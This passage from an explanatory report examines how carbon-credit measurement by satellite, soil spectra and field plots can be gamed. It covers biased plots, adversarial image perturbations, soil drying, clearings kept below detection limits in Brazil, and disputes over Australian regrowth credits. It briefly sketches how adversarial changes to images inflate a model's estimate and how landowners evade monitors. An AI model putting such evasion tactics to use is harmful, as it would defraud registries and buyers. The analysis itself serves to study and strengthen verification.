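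Crediting rules differ in how much they rely on imagery. According to Ament and colleagues, those that accept remote sensing for aboveground biomass include a Verra tool, a Gold Standard method for mangroves and several methods by the certifier Plan Vivo. But Anderson and colleagues write that projects still need field measurements to establish their carbon stocks. In practice, the developer often supplies the field plot data used to train the model.

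The developer's choice of field plots can mislead the model in two ways. Suppose half of a forest is intact, with 250 tonnes of biomass per hectare, and half is degraded, with 150. The true average is 200. If the developer puts 70% of its plots in the intact half, the plots average 220, which is 10% too high. If the imagery distinguishes the two halves, a model can correct this error by learning a separate value for each and applying it to the right area. But if the developer has picked the spots with the thickest trunks within each half, the model cannot correct the error, because those spots look the same from above as the forest around them.

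Field plots are often unrepresentative even when no one intends to cheat. Anderson and colleagues note that they often favour intact forest. The makers of one Oregon map worried that plots contributed by outside organisations did not represent the state's forests, so they corrected the map against the official national inventory. A registry could make the same correction wherever an independent inventory exists, but many tropical countries lack a complete, regularly updated one.

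Developers can also inflate carbon estimates by treating the sample plots differently from the rest of the forest. They usually return to the same plots to measure growth, so they know exactly which trees count. Suppose loggers remove a tenth of the biomass everywhere except in the plots. The next plot survey will show no loss. If the gaps in the canopy are small, the logged forest will still look like the plots, and a model trained on the plots will give it the old carbon value. Weeding, watering or guarding only the plots could also inflate the estimate.

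This risk follows from the incentives, but none of the biomass studies described here documents a case. An auditor could test for it by measuring new plots at random locations and comparing them with the old ones. The US Forest Service keeps the exact locations of its inventory plots confidential and publishes slightly altered coordinates. It does this to protect landowners' privacy, but the secrecy also makes it difficult to give the plots special treatment. It also prevents outsiders from checking a map precisely against the plots, and Hudak and colleagues needed a legal agreement to do so.

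### Altering the file, the reading or the site

Bad plot data trains the model to estimate carbon incorrectly. A cheat could also leave the model alone and change its inputs by altering the image file, the reading that someone reports, or the site before anyone measures it.

An image altered to fool a model, called an adversarial example, can look normal to a person. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get tonnes per hectare. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1 increases the estimate by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10 tonnes per hectare. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can find similar changes by taking many small steps in whichever direction raises the output.

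Laboratory work on satellite images goes back to at least 2018, when Czaja, Fendley and colleagues attacked image classifiers in purely digital experiments in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (2024) also describes physical attacks, in which a printed patch on the ground confuses a model that detects objects in drone images. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that hid changes to the image in realistic-looking fog and succeeded about 84% of the time on models the attacker could not inspect.

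All of these experiments attacked models that classify or detect things, such as types of scene. *TrueBranch* (Santamaria, Dao and colleagues, 2020) raises the possibility that a landowner could alter drone images in this way to increase a forest payment. None of these works demonstrates an attack on a model that estimates biomass or documents an attack in a carbon market. A landowner can't edit the files that a space agency publishes, so the risk is mainly in imagery that the landowner submits. Even then, submitting pictures of a better forest would take much less skill than altering images to fool a model.

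Whoever passes on a sensor's output can change the number without any machine learning, unless the device signs its data or someone else measures the same thing. In finance, traders have made large sums by corrupting data feeds. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) cites the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets, which lost more than $110 million in 2022.

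Their own paper is about the third point of attack, which they call source manipulation. Someone changes the site itself so that untampered sensors report a misleading value. Signed data and secure files do not protect against this, because nobody falsifies a file or a reading.

### Soil carbon and the dry field

Soil is especially exposed to source manipulation because sensors measure its carbon indirectly. Satellites can't image what is underground, and Ament and colleagues explain that most maps rely on visible features that tend to accompany soil carbon, such as vegetation and terrain. Priyanka and colleagues conclude that reliable estimates need field samples and laboratory analysis, with remote sensing as a supplement.

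A cheaper alternative to full laboratory analysis is to shine light on the soil and record how much it reflects at each wavelength. A model then predicts carbon from this spectrum. Water absorbs light strongly at some of these wavelengths, so moisture changes the prediction. Seven of the eight models that Song and colleagues trained gave higher carbon readings for drier soil. An owner who dried a field before the measurement could therefore receive credits for carbon the soil does not contain.

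Some services already pay or report based on remote readings. Song and colleagues say that Boomitra, a company that measures soil carbon from space, issues credits from a single central model and offers no safeguard against owners who manipulate the site. They give no evidence that any project, from Boomitra or elsewhere, has dried its soil to earn credits.

### When two sensors can expose a manipulation

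Song and colleagues assume that several models read the same site. Reading i is

reading i = true carbon + a_i × manipulation + noise

The sensitivity a_i is the amount by which one unit of manipulation raises model i's reading. For example, ignoring noise, two models with sensitivities of 1 and 0.2 might report 30 and 22 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. The readings differ by 8, and each unit of manipulation adds 0.8 to the difference, so there are 10 units of manipulation. Subtracting their effect from either reading gives the true value of 20 grams, since 30 − 1 × 10 and 22 − 0.2 × 10 both equal 20. A registry that averaged the two readings would have credited 26 grams.

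Suppose that both sensitivities are 1 and both models report 30. The soil might hold 20 grams and manipulation might add 10, or the soil might hold 30 with no manipulation. More models of the same kind would also report 30, so they couldn't distinguish between these cases.

Therefore, no payment rule based only on the reports can deter the owner from manipulating them, provided the rule never leaves an honest owner worse off for having more carbon. An owner with 20 grams who manipulates by 10 sends the same reports as an honest owner with 30, so the rule must give both the same payments and penalties. The honest owner with 30 does at least as well as an honest owner with 20, so the manipulator does at least as well as by staying honest. The registry could penalize high readings, but then it would no longer be paying for carbon.

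By the theorem, such rules can identify and deter source manipulation if and only if the sensitivities are not all equal. The result depends on the assumption that manipulation costs the owner nothing. If drying a field is expensive, the expense alone may deter some owners. Even when the sensitivities are all equal, a registry can identify and deter manipulation by using information other than the reports, such as data from a moisture sensor that the owner doesn't control.

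In practice, the sensitivities need to differ substantially. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.2, the estimate of true carbon is 1.25 times the second reading minus 0.25 times the first. If each reading has independent noise of size σ, the noise in the estimate is about 1.3σ, compared with 0.7σ for a plain average. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.9, the estimate is ten times the second reading minus nine times the first, with noise of about 13σ. For more than two models, Song and colleagues use weighted least squares, which finds the values of carbon and manipulation that best fit all the readings and gives noisier models less weight.

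All this depends on the people who run the models reporting their output truthfully. To encourage that, the scheme asks each one for a bell curve instead of a single number and pays according to how well the curve predicts another participant's reading. The score is

score = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to z, and y is the other participant's reading. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. Lower scores earn more, and when everyone else is honest, reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. But the score depends only on the gaps between reports. If a manipulation raises every reading by the same amount, all the scores stay the same, so this payment cannot make up for a lack of variety among the sensors.

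### The test on soil spectra

To see how much real models differ, Song and colleagues trained eight of them on 37,280 European soil spectra with matching laboratory measurements. They then altered the spectra to imitate wetter soil and measured how much each model's predictions changed. The sensitivities, scaled so that the largest is 1, ranged from 0.004 to 1, which easily meets the theorem's condition. However, the model with a sensitivity of 0.004 explained only 8% of the variation in carbon, compared with about half for the best model, so it was almost as insensitive to carbon as to moisture.

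They then simulated readings for true values drawn from 17,231 soils and compared ways of combining those readings. "Full manipulation" here means a manipulation as large as the true value, which would double the most sensitive model's reading.

| Way of combining the readings | Average size of error, honest owner | Average size of error, full manipulation | Net over-crediting, full manipulation |
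|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25% | 58% | +53% |
| Average weighted by precision | 24% | 61% | +57% |
| Agreement between models | 49% | 60% | +31% |
| Joint estimate of carbon and manipulation | 57% | 57% | −1.3% |

Song and colleagues label the row with 57% over-crediting "Boomitra" because they believe the company combines data using the averaging rule. They tested only that rule, not the company's service.

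The over-crediting figures follow almost directly from the assumptions. The eight sensitivities average 0.53, so a manipulation of 100% raises the plain average by 53%. The simulation doesn't show that an owner could dry a real field enough to produce that effect.

The joint estimate removes nearly all the bias, but it measures individual fields poorly. When the owner is honest, its typical error is 57%, more than twice that of the precision-weighted average. Even under full manipulation, it is only slightly closer to the truth on a typical field. However, it overestimates some fields and underestimates others, so its errors should largely cancel over many fields, whereas those of the other rules add up to excess credits. A large programme might therefore accept the larger errors on individual fields, though a farmer whose income depends on one field has good reason to object.

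Song and colleagues also ran the trained models directly on 7,456 altered spectra that they had kept out of training. As the simulated soil got wetter, the estimates from three ordinary ways of combining the predictions went from about 14% too high to around 50% too low. The joint estimate stayed between 17% and 26% too high. Moisture affected it little, but it still reflected the models' tendency to overpredict. The test simulated wetter soil, whereas an owner committing the fraud would gain by drying it.

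### Catching the owner

A registry could set credits using the more accurate average and use the joint estimate only to detect cheating. The owner would deposit a stake and lose it whenever the estimated manipulation exceeded a threshold. A threshold that wrongly accuses 5% of honest owners detects only a small share of cheaters.

| Manipulation, as a share of true carbon | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
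| 20% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 29.4% |

An honest owner risks losing the stake too, so the deterrent is only the extra risk that cheating brings. The smallest stake that works is

stake = gain from cheating ÷ (chance of detection − chance of false accusation)

At $15 per tonne of CO2, Song and colleagues calculate that an honest owner of one typical hectare earns $4,269 per round of measurement. Manipulating by 20% would add $483 and raise the risk of detection by only about 2.7 percentage points, so deterring it takes a stake of $17,785, roughly four times the honest income. An honest owner would also lose the stake in one round out of 20, an average loss of about $890 a round, which is more than the cheat would gain. Few farmers would accept such terms. The stake would be practical only with much better detection or a second check before anyone loses money.

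Detection might be better than these figures suggest, because they assume that the models' errors are independent. All eight models use the same spectrum and tend to make similar errors, which cancel when their estimates are compared. In a simulation with strongly correlated errors, the chance of detecting a 50% manipulation rose from 14% to 47%.

Song and colleagues simulated the wetting and had no spectra of the same soils measured both wet and dry. They don't know whether the sensitivities stay the same across seasons and soil types. The guarantee also fails if the people running the models collude. If all eight add the same amount to their reports, the credits rise and neither the scores nor the manipulation estimate reveals it.

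The method also looks for only one kind of manipulation, whose effect on each model's estimate the registry already knows. An owner who can choose among manipulations would look for one that shifts all the estimates by nearly the same amount. To tell several manipulations apart, a registry needs at least one more model than there are manipulations, and each manipulation must shift the models' estimates in a different pattern.

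Some tricks would work against any combination of sensors. If an owner works compost into the few spots where crews always take samples, those spots will contain more carbon, and every accurate instrument will measure the same increase. The registry can detect this only by sampling somewhere the owner did not expect.

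## Detecting forest clearing when landowners know the system's limits

A project's credits also depend on how much clearing its monitoring detects. The designers of a change-detection system decide which changes to count, and every such decision leaves out some real clearing. A landowner who knows the rules can clear forest in ways the system doesn't count.

Suppose people used to clear 100 hectares of a forest each year in large patches, all of which the system recorded. Once a project starts, they clear 40 hectares a year in large patches and 50 in patches too small for the system to record. The system shows that clearing fell by 60 hectares a year, which would avoid 24,000 tonnes of CO2 at 400 tonnes per hectare. Clearing actually fell by 10 hectares, which avoids 4,000 tonnes.

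### What Brazil's systems leave out

The best evidence on this problem comes from law enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon, where landowners were trying to avoid fines rather than earn credits. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, runs two monitoring systems there, PRODES, which measures annual deforestation, and DETER, which sends alerts to the environmental police.

| Design choice | PRODES | DETER as first built in 2004 |
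|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearing counted | 6.25 hectares | 25 hectares |
| Width of a pixel | 20 to 30 metres | 250 metres |
| Images used | The clearest from the dry season | Daily, all year |
| Results | Once a year | Every two weeks, then daily from 2011 |

DETER's 25-hectare limit came from its satellite, because that area is only four of its pixels. The 6.25-hectare limit in PRODES is more of a choice. INPE maps clearings as small as about 0.1 hectares but leaves those below the limit out of the published figures to keep the series consistent, according to Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia*. PRODES does count a clearing that grows past 6.25 hectares over several years. An owner who wants 60 hectares of pasture could therefore escape DETER with three separate patches of 20 hectares, but would need ten patches of 6 hectares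 to stay out of PRODES as well.

PRODES also excludes some land. Once it records an area as cleared, it never returns that area to the forest map, so people can cut the regrowth without adding to the deforestation total. For most of its history, it also left out dry and scrubby woodland in the Amazon.

Cloud has left DETER with few clear views between December and March. PRODES usually detects forest clearing from those months, but only after the crew and its tractors have gone. In Brazil, officers can seize or destroy equipment only if they catch people using it.

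Much thinning goes uncounted too. World Resources Institute's *Data and Methods* explains that the worldwide map of tree loss doesn't count a fall in canopy cover from 70% to 40%. The canopy can close within one to four years after selective logging, although *An integrated remote sensing and GIS approach for monitoring areas* notes that the carbon takes much longer to recover. *A large net carbon loss attributed to anthropogenic and natural disturbances* reports an aerial laser survey of the southern Brazilian Amazon, which found that logging and clearing each affected 0.7% of the forest between flights, while fire affected 2.8%.

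### The gap that opened after 2008

Until 2008, PRODES was mainly a scientific record. The government then began using it to restrict farm credit in districts with heavy clearing and to identify owners who could face fines, embargoes or prison. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this changed what PRODES measured by comparing it with Global Forest Change, the worldwide map used in the early over-crediting studies, which landowners had no reason to avoid.

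| Average forest loss (km² a year) | 2002–2008 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| PRODES | 19,000 | 5,000 |
| Global Forest Change | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The two series differed significantly only after the change. The researchers divided the region into 4,931 squares, each 30 km across, and estimated how much more clearing PRODES would have recorded if it had followed the global map. They concluded that PRODES had missed nearly 9,000 km².

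The gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso and north-eastern Pará, where farmland is valuable. Many large landowners there had hired mapping experts to register their properties, and those experts knew how PRODES classified each piece of land. Richards and colleagues argue that these owners had the motive and the knowledge to clear land that PRODES didn't monitor. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody asked the owners or their consultants what they had discussed.

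### Explanations that need no evasion

The University of Maryland researchers who make the global map reprocessed its data from 2011 onwards with better methods but left earlier years unchanged, and they warn users about inconsistencies. The new methods can't explain why the series had already separated in 2009 and 2010, but they may have widened the gap later. Weisse and Potapov (2021), in *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data*, say that the changes affected the Brazilian Amazon less than other regions because large clearings dominated there. The dispute is about small clearings, so this is only partly reassuring.

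A bigger difficulty is that the gap could have opened without any landowner changing tactics. The global map detected only about 73% of the clearing that PRODES recorded, but it also detected 5,000 to 6,000 km² a year in patches too small for PRODES. Suppose that small clearings stayed at 6,000 km² a year while enforcement cut large ones from 19,000 to 5,000. The global map would then show about 19,900 km² a year in the first period (0.73 × 19,000 + 6,000) and about 9,700 in the second (0.73 × 5,000 + 6,000), both very close to the real averages. In this example, the two maps agree in the first period only because the large clearings that the global map missed happened to balance the small ones that PRODES left out.

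Kalamandeen and colleagues found signs of such a coincidence when they compared the two maps only on land that PRODES monitors. The global map showed about 34% less loss than PRODES in 2001–2003 and about 72% more in 2012–2014. Patches under 6.25 hectares rose from about 23% of the loss in 2004 to 53% in 2013. This shift could have happened without any increase in small clearings, because a 74% fall in large ones would be enough to produce it. The loss recorded by PRODES, which counts only large clearings, fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012.

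Counting patches is a better test, because landowners avoiding the PRODES limit should have made more clearings just below it. Across the whole Amazon, the yearly number of patches between 1 and 6.25 hectares rose by only 3% from 2001–2007 to 2008–2014. The number under 1 hectare rose by 31%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Small clearings also increased in Bolivia, where enforcement was weaker. There could still have been local evasion in Brazil that doesn't show up in these figures. Counting patches by exact size on either side of the limit would make it easier to detect.

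Fire also complicates the comparison, because the global map counts some burned forest as lost and PRODES does not. Richards's team treated satellite records of fires as support for their result, since fires and global forest loss both spiked in 2010 and 2012. *Non-deforestation drivers of fires are increasingly important sources of aerosol* found that the number of fires per square kilometre of official deforestation rose two- to threefold after 2008. Either PRODES was missing more clearing or more fires were unrelated to clearing, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

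The 9,000 km² is therefore better evidence of how much clearing PRODES failed to record than of how much clearing landowners shifted to avoid detection. The undercount still matters for carbon accounting, because estimated emissions for 2009–2013 are about 250 million tonnes of carbon using PRODES and more than 500 million using the global map.

### Old owners or new ones

Assunção, Gandour and colleagues (2015), in *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size*, tested whether large landowners were breaking up their clearings to escape detection or had been stopped by enforcement. Large landowners should still account for most of the clearing in the first case, while smallholders' share should have grown in the second. The researchers laid PRODES maps for 2002 to 2012 over the boundaries of 71,143 registered properties in Mato Grosso and Pará. They focused on patches under 25 hectares, which DETER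 could not detect.

| | Mato Grosso | Pará |
|---|---|---|
| Large properties' share of clearing | About 70% throughout | From 60% to about 40% |
| Small properties' share | Under 10% throughout | From 15% to about 40% |
| Fall in clearing on large properties | More than 90% | More than 90% |
| Fall in clearing on small properties | More than 90% | 69% |

Small patches made up a growing share of the clearing in both Mato Grosso and Pará. In Mato Grosso, the same kinds of landowner did the clearing as before, which fits the idea that they had adapted to DETER. In Pará, much of the change came from smallholders, who had always cleared small patches and kept doing so while large landowners cleared less.

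The Mato Grosso result has the same weakness as the comparison of maps. Clearing fell by more than 90% on properties of every size, so small patches could have made up a larger share of the remaining clearing just because large ones had almost disappeared. *Property-level assessment of change in forest clearing patterns* (Pessoa, Gandour and colleagues, 2017), the published version, describes the evidence of strategic adaptation as suggestive, not causal.

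The sample also leaves out many of the people most likely to evade detection. Registration was voluntary for most of the period, and owners who planned to clear had good reason not to register. By 2012, registered properties contained less than a quarter of the clearing in each state. The study's clearing data also came from PRODES, so it excluded anyone who had kept their clearings below 6.25 hectares.

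Patch size does not reliably show who is clearing forest. Climate Policy Initiative's *Settlements in Focus* (2024) reports that much of the clearing in Amazon smallholder settlements is in large patches, which most settlers could not afford to clear.

### Monitoring still reduced clearing

Even if some landowners evaded DETER, it may have saved a great deal of forest. Its effect is hard to measure because officers go where clearing is worst, which can make enforcement look as if it causes deforestation. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) addresses this problem by using variation in cloud cover. When cloud covered a municipality, DETER sent fewer alerts and the police issued fewer fines there, for reasons unrelated to how much its landowners wanted to clear. The study accounts for rainfall, temperature and fixed differences between places, and measures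 clearing the following year.

Assunção, Gandour and Rocha estimate that raising enforcement by half cut deforestation by 25% across 521 municipalities between 2006 and 2016. The 2019 working-paper version, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, estimated that halving enforcement would raise deforestation by 44%. It also found no evidence that clearing had moved to neighbouring areas.

Both estimates use PRODES to measure the outcome, so clearing that moved into small patches or excluded land would count as a success. As a partial check, the global map shows forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon falling by 49.5% between 2001–2007 and 2008–2014, so most of the improvement can't have been an artifact of PRODES. Enforcement doesn't explain the whole fall, because farm prices and other policies changed in the same years.

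In *Estimating the Value of Near-real-time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation*, Mullan, West and colleagues estimate that DETER prevented about 470,000 km² of clearing between 2001 and 2015, more than twice the clearing recorded in that period. The estimate depends heavily on a model of how owners would have responded to prices without the alerts. The cloud study supports a large effect, but it can't confirm a figure that high.

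Later events also suggest that enforcement affects how people clear forest. Leal Filho et al. (2026) report that patches over 100 hectares fell from 44% of the cleared area in 2004 to 17% in 2012, while the police were concentrating on them. By 2022, after enforcement had weakened, their share had risen to 47%.

### What current systems detect

DETER now detects clearings smaller than its original 25-hectare limit. Trained interpreters examine sharper images every day for clearing, mining, burn scars and selective logging, and a separate team checks their alerts. In November 2021, INPE added DETER-R, a radar system that worked through cloud and could map areas as small as 0.4 hectares, with an estimated false-alarm rate of 0.26%. It ran until August 2024, and its successor, DETER-RT, is still in development. NASA Earth Observatory's *Faster Detection of Forest Loss* (2026) describes a new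 method for the Amazon that delivers alerts more than three months sooner than existing methods.

PRODES now maps clearings down to 1 hectare, but the official annual rate still counts only those above 6.25 hectares, according to Global Forest Watch (2026). In the global data for 2025, excluding fires, smaller patches fell by 43% and larger ones by 39%, so there was no sign that people switched to small clearings that year.

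*Evaluation of operational satellite-based disturbance detection products in Brazilian primary forests* (Potapov, Turubanova and colleagues, 2026) tested three other systems against 850 sample pixels that experts had classified from sharper images. In each table cell, the first percentage is for 2023 and the second is for 2024.

| System | Share of cleared area detected | Share of partial damage detected |
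|---|---|---|
| MapBiomas Alerta, in which analysts confirm alerts | 64%, 65% | Almost none |
| Tree Cover Loss, the current global map | 82%, 94% | 9%, 26% |
| Tropical Moist Forest, from the European Commission | 66%, 63% | 44%, 35% |

The system that was best at detecting clearing was poor at detecting partial damage, meaning surface fires and floods that kill some of the trees, so a project that relied on one map would leave a predictable gap in its monitoring. The European system missed a lot of clearing because its forest mask had already classified the land as something other than forest. About half of the sample points where experts saw deforestation were on such land, although the images showed tall, dense trees. Several of the researchers help produce the systems they tested, but teams from two of those systems had to agree on every sample point.

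A registry can avoid a minimum patch size by estimating the cleared area from random sample points, which Weisse and Potapov recommend for measuring trends. Random points land in small clearings as often as in large ones of the same total area, so an owner gains nothing by splitting up a clearing. But the estimate can be imprecise because clearing is rare. If a project loses 0.3% of its forest in a year, 1,000 random points will hit about three cleared spots on average, and could easily hit one or six by chance. A project could place more points where the risk is high, as Verra's contractors may do for whole jurisdictions. Interpreters will still miss thinning unless the images are sharp enough to show it.

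### Timing and concealment outside carbon markets

People also adjust their activity to a sensor's schedule. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers burn rice stubble to clear fields for the next crop, and officials count the fires with satellites that pass over between late morning and early afternoon. Continuous monitoring by other satellites shows that burning has moved into the late afternoon. Farmers are likely burning later to avoid the satellites, but they may also be waiting for local inspectors to go home. The official count now misses many of the fires, and the research group iFOREST reported in 2025 that it had fallen much further than the area burned.

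The evidence is clearer for air pollution in the United States, where many monitors ran only one day in six on a published schedule. The economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the air on different days and found it slightly dirtier when the monitors were off. Ordinary working patterns can't explain this, because monitoring every sixth day rotates through all the days of the week. Cities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, so officials may have contributed to the difference by asking people to cut emissions on those days. They couldn't time warnings this way if the schedule were unpredictable.

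Satellites use the heat and light of open flames to estimate how much waste gas oil and gas producers burn, but producers can hide the flame by burning the gas inside enclosed chambers, as some now do. Enclosure also reduces glare and noise and can burn the gas more completely, and some regulators require it, so its use is little evidence that a company is trying to avoid detection. Gas meters would show whether a company that disappeared from the satellite record had stopped burning gas.

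## Judging regrowth by satellite: the Australian dispute

Landowners in Brazil could escape notice by keeping each clearing below the minimum size that a satellite system recorded. Developers who earn credits for regrowth instead need tree cover to rise above a threshold. In Australia, researchers, developers and the Clean Energy Regulator, the government agency that issues the credits, have argued for years about whether such projects are growing any forest, with both sides citing remote sensing.

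### How the projects earn credits

"Human-induced regeneration" is the regrowth of native forest, without planting, after people remove whatever was suppressing it. Most of the projects are on dry outback grazing land, and most claim to restore forest by reducing livestock and feral animal numbers. Macintosh, Evans and colleagues, the scheme's leading critics, report in *Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects* that there were 465 projects in mid-2024, on 42 million hectares and with almost 44 million credits. The method closed to new projects in 2023, but existing ones can still earn credits.

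The developer draws the boundaries of the credited areas inside the property. The land must be capable of growing forest but have had none for the previous ten years. Grazing, weeds or clearing must have been suppressing its regrowth. Forest here means trees at least 2 metres tall whose crowns cover at least 20% of the ground, on a patch of at least 0.2 hectares.

Credits are based on a government model called FullCAM, not on measured growth. In the model, the credited area starts with little woody biomass, and a forest of uniform age then fills all of it, following an S-shaped curve up to the most the land can support. This saves money because measuring small gains over huge areas is expensive. But until a check stops it, a project can earn credits for trees that never grew.

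The regulator's guidelines and the scheme's rules divide the credited land into cells, which get smaller as the project ages.

| Check | Size of cell | Canopy cover required |
|---|---|---|
| First, between years 6 and 10 | 100 hectares | 7.5%, or a rise of 5 percentage points in five years |
| Second, from year 10 | 10 hectares | 10%, or a rise of 5 points in five years |
| Final, at about year 15 | 0.2 hectares | 20% on at least 90% of the credited area |

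At the first check, a cell can also pass if it has enough young trees to become forest. Developers may remove land that fails, along with its credits, or pause its modelled growth. Many older projects have more than 20 years between the start of growth and the final check, because they backdated that start but their deadline runs from registration.

### Passing a check without regrowth

Suppose a developer enrols a 100-hectare cell with old trees on it. Their crowns cover 10% of the ground on 60 hectares and 2% on the other 40. Average cover is 6.8%, so the cell fails the first check. Any one of three changes would let it pass without any new trees.

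| Change | Calculation | Canopy cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | (60 × 10 + 40 × 2) ÷ 100 | 6.8% |
| Leave out 20 of the barest hectares | (60 × 10 + 20 × 2) ÷ 80 | 8.0% |
| Report in a wet year, when the crowns cover a fifth more ground | 6.8 × 1.2 | 8.2% |
| Use the national forest map | (60 × 12.5 + 40 × 2.5) ÷ 100 | 8.5% |

The national map classes each 25-metre pixel as non-woody (under 5% canopy), sparse woody (5 to 19%) or forest (20% or more). When the regulator uses this map to check a cell, it assigns these classes canopy cover values of 2.5%, 12.5% and 20%. A pixel whose canopy thickens from 4% to 6% after good rain therefore appears to gain 10 percentage points.

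These tactics have limits. Developers earn no credits on bare land they leave out, and the rules are meant to remove land that isn't regenerating. But in this example the model still simulates a new forest growing on the remaining 80 hectares, even though three-quarters of that land already had scattered trees. Developers must also use recent imagery, so they can't go back to the wettest year on record, but the first check can take place at any time in a five-year window.

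A developer who includes enough old trees in a project at the outset can pass the checks without any regrowth. A cell with 12% canopy on the day of registration meets the 7.5% and 10% thresholds immediately, and would still pass if its canopy shrank to 10%. Macintosh, Evans and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Analysis of Brack report on Human Induced Regeneration Gateway Regeneration Checks*, and report that almost half the credited land they studied had sparse trees or forest when the projects were registered. The regulator allowed developers to include such land, so this is evidence of a weak rule, not fraud.

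### Two studies of the credited land

In March 2024, Andrew Macintosh of the Australian National University and his colleagues published a study of 182 projects, which had received more than 27 million credits according to ANU's *Forest regeneration projects failing to offset carbon emissions* (2024). The researchers used the national forest map to track tree cover across all 3.4 million hectares of credited land, and compared it with cover in strips up to 3 km wide around each project. Cover on the credited land had changed little, and had mostly risen and fallen with cover on the neighbouring land. Macintosh said in a report carried by AuctionsPlus that cover had fallen or barely changed in almost 80% of the projects. The researchers said that 75 projects had received enough credits to imply forest on nearly all their credited land, but that forest cover there had grown by only 1.8%.

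The later non-compliance study covered 116 projects registered before 2017, which had more time to grow trees. It used another map, Woody Cover Fraction, in which a machine-learning model trained on laser surveys and field plots estimates the percentage of canopy cover. The researchers divided the credited land into 35,362 cells of 100 hectares each.

| Test | Cells that passed |
|---|---|
| People had previously cleared at least 80% of the credited land | 5% |
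| Canopy stayed below the forest threshold before registration | 71% |
| Canopy was at least 7.5% in 2023 | 54% |
| Canopy had risen at least 5 points since the project began | 45% |
| Either of the last two, as the first check requires | 55% |

Canopy cover rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, to 13.3%, but the credits implied a rise of at least 23.4 points. Canopies should have been full in 2023, which came at the end of three unusually wet years. Eighty-seven projects had enough credits to imply that new growth alone had produced forest, but only 27 of them had an average canopy cover of 20% or more, even counting old trees.

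The dispute in the first row of the table is partly legal. The official guide to the original method describes it as applying to land that people had cleared of native vegetation, but the regulator and the environment department say the method doesn't require this. A court could decide what the rule means, since that question doesn't depend on data. The vegetation maps behind the 5% figure don't count land where people had only thinned the trees. However the rule is read, the old trees matter to the carbon accounts because the growth model assumes that the land starts almost bare.

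### Whether the maps miss young trees

The regulator's main evidence comes from reviews of its checks that it commissioned from Cris Brack, a forest scientist and honorary associate professor at the same university. His first review, in 2023, examined 25 projects. *Gateway Regeneration Checks for Human Induced Regeneration projects* (Brack, 2026), his sixth, brought the total to 95, which the Clean Energy Regulator (2026) puts at about 32% of the projects that have reported. He concludes that the checks are sound and that forest cover is increasing in the credited areas.

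Brack had access to far better data than the two satellite studies used. Developers now map canopy from images with pixels of 10 metres or less, and some add lidar surveys from drones or aircraft. Since 2023, the regulator has also been able to send independent ecologists or foresters to doubtful places to measure canopy along lines called transects. Brack gives the total as almost 500 transects in his summary but about 600 in his conclusions.

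On land that the national forest map classes as non-woody, these crews found an average canopy of 12 to 14%, depending on the state. Woody Cover Fraction also underestimated canopy, often showing 0 to 1% where it was 10 to 20%. For the ten newest projects, neither the national forest map nor a second national map, Persistent Green, showed every cell passing. In some projects, most cells failed on one map and passed on the other. Brack concludes that the regulator can use such maps to decide where to look, but not to show that a project has failed.

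Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *National-scale datasets underestimate vegetation recovery*, a peer-reviewed critique of the 2024 study. All four authors work for companies that run these projects. They compared the national forest map with airborne lidar at 500 randomly chosen plots, 100 at each of five project sites.

| Class on the national map | Lidar: non-woody | Lidar: sparse woody | Lidar: forest | Total |
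|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-woody | 131 | 97 | 42 | 270 |
| Sparse woody | 4 | 22 | 55 | 81 |
| Forest | 6 | 14 | 129 | 149 |

The map was right for 282 plots, or 56%, well short of the 85% accuracy the regulator requires of developers' own maps. It showed forest on 149 plots, compared with 226 for lidar. Woody Cover Fraction did better overall but missed most vegetation with less than 20% canopy.

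This is a serious objection to using the national maps to condemn any single project, and it suggests that the 45% failure rate at the first check is too high. But map errors also help the critics, because the scheme originally let developers use national maps to show that their land had no forest. Lidar found forest on 97 (28%) of the 351 plots that the national map placed below the forest threshold. If the map was similarly inaccurate when developers enrolled their land, some of the forest that lidar detects today may have been there from the start. The 71% pass rate on the test for earlier forest would then be too high.

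The regulator also sends crews to points that look weak on the national maps, so the transects probably exaggerate how far the maps' estimates fall below the true values. Similarly, admitting land because its mapped carbon is high favours places where the map overestimates it. Moore's random plots avoid this problem, but they come from only five sites. All 95 projects in Brack's sample had already passed their checks, many after removing land that didn't qualify (the ten newest had cut their credited areas by an average of 5%). His reviews can therefore show whether a pass was justified, but not how often projects fail.

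In July 2024, Brack and Megan Evans, one of Macintosh's co-authors, argued about the maps in public comments on the preprint of the non-compliance study. Brack objected that the canopy estimates were too imprecise to test a threshold as low as 7.5%. Evans replied that the imprecision would matter if the credits were for small gains, but they were for whole forests, which should be easy to see after a decade or more. She added that Australia's greenhouse accounts rely on the national forest map, that most of the projects had used it to draw their credited areas, and that the law accepts it as proof of forest cover at the final check.

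Brack's later measurements partly support Evans. He finds that the maps' bias shrinks as canopy rises towards 30%, roughly the average the credits implied for 2023. Woody Cover Fraction might show almost nothing while a stand grew from 2% to 15%, but it should detect most of the canopy once the stand reached 30%. The lidar results are less favourable to her, because the national forest map missed 97 of the 226 forest plots. The satellite studies probably understate how many trees there are, but this error is unlikely to hide new forest on the scale the credits imply.

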